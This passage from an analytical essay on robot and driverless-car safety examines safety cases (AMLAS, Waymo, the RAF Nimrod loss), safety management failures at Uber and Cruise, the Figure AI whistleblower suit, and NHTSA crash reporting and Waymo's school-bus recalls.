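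If the engineers find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of documentation.

The method is good at making engineers connect a measurement to a hazard, but they still have to choose the right measurement. A model that draws no boxes would meet the requirement about box size, so the safety case needs another requirement for missed pedestrians. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, which engineers have to show in the vehicle's own safety case.

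Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before release. Many newer robots run general-purpose models from another company. The robots' makers would struggle with the data stage, because they didn't choose the training data and may not be able to inspect it.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its method for building a safety case but not the case itself. The top claim is that the taxi service poses no "unreasonable risk". Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards into those from the vehicle's hardware and computing, from the way it drives, and from running the service, such as remote assistance and maintenance.

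*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a new version of Waymo's driving software. Several concern how the software is expected to drive. Waymo tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the outcomes with those of a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the danger. The company also predicts crash rates from real and simulated events, and checks how the car treats pedestrians and cyclists, obeys traffic rules and avoids getting stranded. Other criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with every bug in scope.

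The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a version but limit its mileage, divide that mileage between cities or slow the rollout. These restrictions are sensible when the evidence is uncertain, since fewer miles mean less harm if the safety argument is wrong.

Safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case. The specialists then check that it describes their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2.

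Outsiders can't see the arguments, most of the evidence or the targets that a version has to meet. According to The Verge Today, a Waymo spokesperson said that companies typically share actual safety cases with regulators. Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out of the 2025 paper because they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. That order is reasonable for writing a standard, but without the targets readers can't tell whether a criterion is strict or lenient. The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, but not whether its cars are safe enough, so it doesn't fill this gap.

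### The reasons for writing a case

The argument for safety cases has four premises:

1. A company has to decide whether to release a robot before it can measure directly how often the robot seriously injures people.
2. It therefore has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, none of which is enough alone.
3. Whether the evidence supports release depends on assumptions and reasoning that may be wrong.
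4. People are more likely to find the mistakes if someone writes the assumptions and reasoning down for others to challenge.

The company should therefore write a safety case before release. Kalra and Paddock's calculation supports the premise about measurement, at least for road deaths. Simple machines have less need for several kinds of evidence, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone needs only a short argument. The shelf carrier's case shows how much can depend on one unsupported assumption.

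The premise that writing the reasoning down helps people find mistakes is doubtful. It can help only if somebody reads the document, knows enough to challenge it and has the power to act. This did not happen in the best-known failure of a safety case.

### The loss of the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, in a bay with no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from the aircraft's design and later modifications, and the air force had a chance to find it through a safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, completed the year before the fire. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

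Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Anyone could have seen that the work was unfinished by counting the open entries.

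The people involved in the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years, according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave argues that such safety cases had themselves become dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

Haddon-Cave found a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar complaints. One railway inspector told the inquiry that hiring consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective.

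Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety. He also recommended that the air force write them itself, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. The Nimrod example shows that writing an argument down is not enough to expose its mistakes, but it doesn't show that a case would fail in the same way if informed people read and challenged it.

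### Authors who look for support

One objection to safety cases is that an author who has to argue that a robot is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this objection and attribute it to Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim above the evidence that supports it, and this format can make the bias worse. Haddon-Cave warns that such a tree can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that readers may mistake a complicated diagram for a strong argument.

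One reply is to record the doubts in the safety case. Waymo uses a table instead of a tree, with one column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments. The limitations column would have exposed the missing tests with people bending down. The counter-arguments column may be weaker than its name suggests, because Waymo's template describes it as notes on why the authors rejected alternatives. An author can explain convincingly why one test method is better than another without asking whether the robot is dangerous.

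The Nimrod safety case failed despite independent challenge, which is another proposed safeguard. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the inquiry held QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, partly responsible for the failure. Haddon-Cave also complains that auditors tend to check the process behind a safety case and neglect its substance. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo appears to have the same limitation.

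A reviewer from another company therefore also needs access to the evidence, the skill to challenge it and the authority to delay the release. A good brief for the shelf carrier's reviewer would be to find a way for the robot to hit someone while every claim in the table is true. The reviewer might quickly think of a worker who bends down in front of a waiting robot, because that accident needs no hardware fault and the tests don't include anyone bending down.

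### Putting a number on confidence

Readers of a safety case want to know how likely its top claim is to be true. Suppose that claim depends on ten smaller claims, and experts are 95% confident in each. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If one mistake would make all ten false, the chance is 95%, and if no two could be false at once, it is 50%. The experts' 95% is itself a judgement, so calculating the result to several decimal places would add little.

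Waymo doesn't attempt such a calculation. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues wrote that a fully quantitative total of risks from different sources is "not currently achievable". The company sets a target for each criterion and leaves the overall judgement to its committee and board. This is more honest than a false total, but outsiders can't easily check the decision. A partial remedy is to calculate what happens if each assumption is wrong. For the shelf carrier, if only 90% of people step aside instead of 99%, injuries from missed people rise tenfold, so checking that assumption should come before work on the brakes.

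### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case applies to one version of a robot in one environment, and both change. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, objects that the usual definition of a safety case takes the environment as "given", although nobody can describe a public road completely. He wants developers to argue that the system meets a full set of safety constraints. He has also asked who enforces the limits on where the system operates.

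Software can change faster than people can rewrite a long safety case. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, call for tools that would show which parts of a case an update affects. They see the lack of a standard structure for safety cases as a main obstacle.

To handle updates, Waymo makes its safety case mainly an argument about its approval process. If the process is sound, the company can use it on each new version without rewriting the whole case. But even a good process will sometimes approve a bad version, so the case for any version is only as reassuring as the evidence about that version.

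UL 4600 also relies on safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold. For the shelf carrier, ceiling cameras could count how often people enter the robots' paths. If the count rose from once to three times an hour, expected injuries from missed people would triple, and the company would know before anyone was hurt. Indicators can't cover an assumption nobody wrote down, which is another reason to list assumptions carefully.

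### Do safety cases reduce harm?

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable", and the inquiry concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. These judgements are informed by a detailed investigation, but they don't measure how often safety cases prevent accidents. TÜV SÜD's audit is evidence that Waymo's procedures for managing its safety case follow good practice, but Favarò and colleagues themselves say that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

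Waymo's crash record can't isolate the effect of a safety case either. The company introduced its formal safety case alongside better software, more testing and close monitoring, so a low crash rate could come from any of them.

Comparing an industry's accidents before and after it adopts safety cases would also often be misleading. Industries have frequently adopted them after a disaster, and accidents tend to become less frequent after an unusually bad period even if nothing is done. A fairer comparison would introduce safety cases at some sites earlier than at others, in random order, and count injuries at all of them.

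Serious injuries are rare, so that could take many years. A robot company could get useful evidence sooner by recording every design change that came from writing or reviewing a case. If writing the shelf carrier's case revealed that the 99% was unsupported, and the company then closed an aisle to people, the case would have reduced workers' exposure to the robot. If hundreds of pages led to no changes, the company would have reason to suspect it was producing another Nimrod case.

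## What organisations commit to, and whether they keep to it

An organisation can have a safety case for a machine and keep using the machine while serious risks remain unresolved, as the Royal Air Force did with its Nimrod aircraft. To prevent this, the organisation needs people whose job is to follow up the risks, and managers who listen to them.

A safety management system is the set of standing arrangements an organisation uses to find safety risks, decide what to do about them and follow up. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, divides such a system into four parts. In the warehouse with the shelf carriers, safety policy would set out who is responsible for the robots. Risk management would include deciding whether the robots may use a new aisle, and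 safety assurance would include checking months later whether the speed limit there still works. Safety promotion would cover training and telling pickers about near misses.

Safety culture is the values, attitudes and skills that shape how people in the organisation treat safety. Suppose the warehouse has a written rule that any picker may stop the robots. If a supervisor grumbles about lost output every time someone does, pickers will soon stop using the rule, and it becomes useless even though the management system still looks fine on paper. A small firm can have the opposite problem, where staff notice every hazard but write nothing down, so the firm loses that knowledge when they leave. An auditor can read a management system in an afternoon but has to infer the culture from what people do.

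### What a real commitment contains

Companies often promise to put safety first. Outsiders can check such a promise only if it settles in advance who will do what. For the shelf carriers, that could look like this:

| Part of the commitment | Version nobody can check | Version somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt work | "Safety is everyone's responsibility" | The site safety manager, named in the policy, can stop every robot without asking operations |
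| Threshold | "We will pause if we see a problem" | The robots stop if one hits a person, or if ceiling cameras count five passes within half a metre in a week |
| Independent review | "Experts review our safety" | The reviewer doesn't report to anyone with a delivery target |
| Protection for people who report | "We welcome feedback" | Someone outside the reporter's chain of command must approve any dismissal within a year of a report |
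| Consequence for breach | "We take violations seriously" | A manager who restarts the robots without clearance loses authority over them |

Organisations have to set the threshold for stopping before an incident, because afterwards the people deciding whether to stop usually have a deadline and can find reasons why the incident doesn't count. The other parts also depend on each other. For example, a safety manager with the power to halt work will rarely use it if the previous manager was dismissed for doing so.

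### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's interpretation and response |
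|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects her; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Classed as "other" and assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay put or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
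| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed as "other", partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classed as a bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to avoid her. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that had not yet moved. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing a road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because its operators regularly encountered such pedestrians and trained for them on a closed course with motorised dummies.

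The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake (7 m/s²) and how fast the braking could build up (5 m/s³). If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. Afterwards, it braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash completely. Uber set these rules to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

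Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the crash. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and the limit on how quickly braking could increase meant the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking at once within both limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If braking could have increased at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

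The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. However, a British research centre recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

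### The operator nobody was checking

Only the operator was left to prevent the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

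Uber banned phones at the wheel and could dismiss operators who broke the rule. A camera recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine more training. Uber should have realised from this that the rule wasn't working. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

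A severe penalty does little to deter misconduct if checks are rare. If a supervisor checked one shift in 200 at random, an operator who watched television on every shift would go uncaught for about a working year on average.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried a second person, who took notes on a laptop. Uber then had the driver take the notes on a tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The second person had also watched the road, and their presence had made it harder for the driver to watch a show.

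Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Combining the two roles is a bad idea even if the manager is capable, because the person responsible for keeping the cars running also has to decide when to stop them. The division also applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, and didn't test the operator even after the crash.

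The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. Putting the operator first is debatable, since the NTSB itself says people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. A company that depends on someone doing this for hours should expect lapses and plan for them.

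Uber had removed or neglected three protections, any one of which might have saved Herzberg: the brakes, the second operator and the review of recordings. Nobody at the company had the job of noticing that all three were gone. Uber's patchy drug testing had no bearing on the crash, so it is much more open to the objection that investigators who search a company after a death will always find neglected policies. Uber's rivals may have tested just as patchily and been luckier.

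### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing the next day and later withdrew from Arizona. It brought in a former NTSB chairman to advise on its safety culture, KQED reported. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

By then each car had two operators again, and a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The company also set up a safety department separate from the development team, and any employee could ask to stop testing.

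Several of these changes were easy, and Uber could have made them before the crash. It could have put the second operator back at any time. Uber had treated the radar conflict as a reason to turn off Volvo's braking, but engineers resolved the conflict by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

Uber expected to have its full safety management system in place by 2024. It sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, before then, so nobody can say whether the reforms would have lasted once the pressure to expand returned.

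Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). The operator, who had the least power over how Uber ran its tests, received the only criminal penalty, three years' probation after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, failed in a different way. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its taxis, which also hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the taxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

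Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable way to reach a safe state after a scrape along the side of a car, but not when someone is under the car. Cruise could probably have survived this technical mistake as a business, but its conduct over the following days did the company more damage.

CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* describes several meetings in which Cruise employees who knew about the dragging showed officials a video of the accident that did not play properly. The employees did not mention the dragging and relied on the video to show it. Cruise blamed "internet connectivity issues" for regulators receiving only part of the 45-second recording (Electrek, *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident*, 2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped,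 and that it learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's handling of an accident. Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024) reports that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and criticised poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators. The firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024).

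That finding deserves some caution, partly because Cruise paid for the law firm's report, as Welch (2024) notes in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. The law firm may have been right about the people in the meetings, but "no intentional deception" is a poor summary of the whole affair given what Cruise later admitted.

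Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in that case, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were trivial for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permit was more serious, and Cruise stopped operating across the country, dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

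A simple rule would have helped here. If Cruise had required a named person to send regulators a written summary of every serious crash before any meeting, the sentence "the car dragged her 20 feet" would have arrived whatever the state of the internet connection. Leaving it out would then have been a decision with somebody's name on it. (The legal duties to report crashes are a separate matter.)

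### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The evidence about humanoid robots is much weaker, because it comes from one side of a dispute. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that wants to put humanoids into homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns.

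Gruendel alleges that when he arrived, the company had no incident-reporting system, risk-assessment process or formal safety procedures. He says the chief executive and chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. According to the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot in a July 2025 impact test produced twenty times the force at which pain begins, and more than twice the force Gruendel calculated would fracture an adult skull. In another alleged incident, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

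If the complaint uses the same pain thresholds as ISO, the robot's impact was ten times the limit for brief contact with most of the body, and twenty times the limit for the face and skull. Factory arms can hit harder, but fences keep people away from them, so a powerful robot isn't necessarily unsafe. The more serious allegation is that employees worked near this one without barriers or a reliable emergency stop.

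Gruendel also alleges in his complaint that Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan and weakened it after they had invested, and that it dropped work to certify the emergency stop. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, weeks after giving him a raise and a good review. He says the company's stated reason was a "change in business direction" (Kalil, 2025, *'Skull-Cracking Force'*).

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods it would disprove in court. When the suit became public in late November 2025, Figure had not filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations. Many of the allegations could be checked against records, such as the impact measurements, the messages to executives and the two versions of the safety plan, so a trial could settle them fairly well. The raise and the two different explanations for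 the dismissal would help Gruendel if he can document them, although companies sometimes praise people shortly before dismissing them.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in relying on a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss. Gruendel could apparently recommend measures but not impose them. Under the rule in the table above, someone outside his chain of command would have had to approve his dismissal, and would have recorded why.

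### A pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six robot makers published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to look into technical features that would make arming a robot harder. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

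The pledge sets a fairly clear threshold but lacks the other parts of a checkable commitment. No outside body monitors it, and a company that broke it would face only bad publicity.

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a military exercise in Cambodia. News outlets identified the robot as one of Unitree's, and the company said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. If that is true, the army could have bought the robot through a dealer, and Unitree may have kept to the pledge. The pledge restricts only the makers, who have little control over how people use a robot that anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars. Reviewing customers, as the makers promised to do, might have prevented this, but outsiders can't tell how carefully Unitree does so, and the promise applies only "when possible", which excuses almost any lapse.

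Terms of sale are stronger. Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to use its robots as weapons, so it can act against a buyer who does, but only if it finds out and wants to enforce the contract.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a binding internal rule, permits autonomous weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The January 2023 edition requires senior officials responsible for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve such a weapon before formal development begins. A similar group must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The directive also sets testing requirements.

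A programme manager can't ignore the review as a company can ignore an open letter, because the project needs the signatures. But the reviewers all work for the department that wants the weapon. Some types are exempt, including certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive, although Congress has required it to report any change within 30 days, which stops it from loosening the rule quietly. The robot makers could easily do something similar by promising to announce any change to their pledge and any armed use of their robots that they learn about.

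### Do safety management systems reduce injuries?

Uber's investigators recommended a safety management system, and aviation regulators require airlines to have one. There is some evidence that these systems prevent injuries, but less than this support would suggest.

Robson and colleagues (2007), in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*, searched for studies of how these systems affect workers' injuries and related costs. Thirteen studies met their quality standard, but they rated only one as high quality. The results were mostly favourable, but the team declined to recommend for or against the systems because the studies were few and mostly weak, and the systems varied so much. Thomas (2012), in a review for Australia's transport safety investigators, also found little good evidence and no agreement on which parts of a system improve safety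 most.

Careful companies are more likely to adopt a safety management system, which is the main difficulty in measuring its effect. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate this selection from the effect of the system itself by comparing American workplaces certified under the OHSAS 18001 standard with similar uncertified ones. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% relative to the others. This is the most useful of the three estimates, though it could be too high if the certified companies hired better managers or bought safer machines at the same time.

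It is doubtful that the 20% applies to robots. Most workplace injuries are strains, slips and cuts, which happen often enough for a company to see whether its measures work. Serious robot injuries are rare, and a company may go years without one whether or not it manages its robots well. Suppose a fleet of shelf carriers injures, on average, one worker a year without a management system and 0.8 with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need records totalling about 350 years from fleets with the system and another 350 from fleets without it.

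On the other hand, Uber's failures were ordinary management failures that would have been easy to find. A supervisor who watched a few hours of recordings each week would have seen operators looking at their phones, and a safety manager with a list of the car's protections would have seen that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. It therefore makes sense to judge a management system for robots first by the problems it catches. Each month, a company could plant a fault among its robots, such as a switched-off scanner or an expired brake inspection, without telling the safety team, and record how long the team takes to find it.

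## Incident reports, recalls and legal duties

After a real incident, somebody has to report what happened, investigate the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. Companies use this process to correct mistakes they missed before release. When a safety team finds a planted fault, such as a switched-off scanner, it only has to switch the scanner back on.

An incident is an event in which a robot caused harm or could have. An incident without harm is a near miss. A defect is a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or software. American vehicle law deals with defects that create an unreasonable safety risk. In a recall, the manufacturer formally declares such a defect and remedies it free of charge. For software, the remedy may be an update that the cars received weeks before the recall.

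### What driverless-car companies must report

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of driverless cars. The order applies if the automated system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian, within five days, and lesser crashes monthly.

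An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed these rules. Before then, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten days. They also had to report minor scrapes, but the monthly reports now cover only crashes that cause more than about $1,000 of property damage. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore partly reflect the new threshold.

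A Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, so it needs checking. In a letter for the investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo what caused the incident, how the company first learned of it, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

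The order has two large gaps. It doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, though 20 crashes in 1 million miles is a much worse record than 20 in 100 million. It also covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report that its car broke a traffic law and narrowly missed someone. Even for crashes, the regulator depends on companies to report candidly, which Cruise failed to do.

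### Waymo's cars and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The taxi then drove round the front of the bus and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The document listed that one incident and no reports from Waymo. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged that other such incidents had probably happened.

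Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. The hazard came from the interaction between the existing feature and the new predictions.

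Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. On 2 December the company's Safety Board decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile recorded violations with cameras on its buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed.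 Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because installation ran until 17 November.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Waymo declined. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked by email whether Waymo would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

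In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. The total number of violations had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and The Texas Tribune reported in March that the district had issued 25 tickets since August.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Correcting the car's prediction software could not have prevented this mistake. A simple safeguard would be to make the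 car wait whenever the remote worker's answer conflicts with what its cameras detect.

### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026)).

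Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the regulator's filing. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. The query was still open on 23 November, when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two further recalls.

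Austin's figures don't show the pattern that NHTSA describes. The city's school district had documented 19 violations by about 20 November 2025 and added only about six more by March. Atlanta's schools recorded six in all. NHTSA is probably therefore also counting incidents from other places, later months or Waymo's own records, but it has kept the totals confidential.

The fix could also have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. If there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the 36 school weeks after it, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7. If the fleet grew in that time, the rate per mile would have fallen further. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

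Waymo's claim has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but a count of violations from the cars' own recordings would be much better evidence.

### Checking a change to a learned system

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (January 2026), Koopman argues that the episode means Waymo's safety argument has collapsed. He counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but the recall report describes that same update, so the recall was not a second fix.

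Koopman's objection to Waymo's diagnosis is stronger. Waymo described cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too early, but Koopman says many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. If he is right, at least three problems led to the same violation: moving off too early, not responding to the bus at all, and bad advice from a remote worker. Tests could confirm that the November fix solved the first problem while cars kept passing buses because of the other two. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the dangerous outcome occurs, whatever the cause.

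Showing that the cars rarely pass buses illegally takes many trials. In the car park, if each approach to a bus took five minutes, two cars could make 96 approaches in four hours. Even if there were no violations, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the cars pass illegally less than about 3% of the time. A useful test would need far more approaches, with varied buses, roads and light.

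Engineers also need to test behaviour that they didn't mean to change. Waymo's August release changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and the cars became worse at waiting for school buses. Running the same school-bus scenarios on every release would help, but each scenario has to last long enough to show whether a waiting car moves off too early.

Koopman compares Waymo unfavourably with human drivers. The 24 violations in Austin came from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates that about 1% of human drivers got a ticket. But a taxi that runs 5,000 hours a year is on the road 12.5 times as long as a private car that runs 400, which could explain the whole gap. He also cites a police official's figure that 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. This is weak evidence that they learned from the first, because with a 1%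 chance of a ticket, about 99% would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing.

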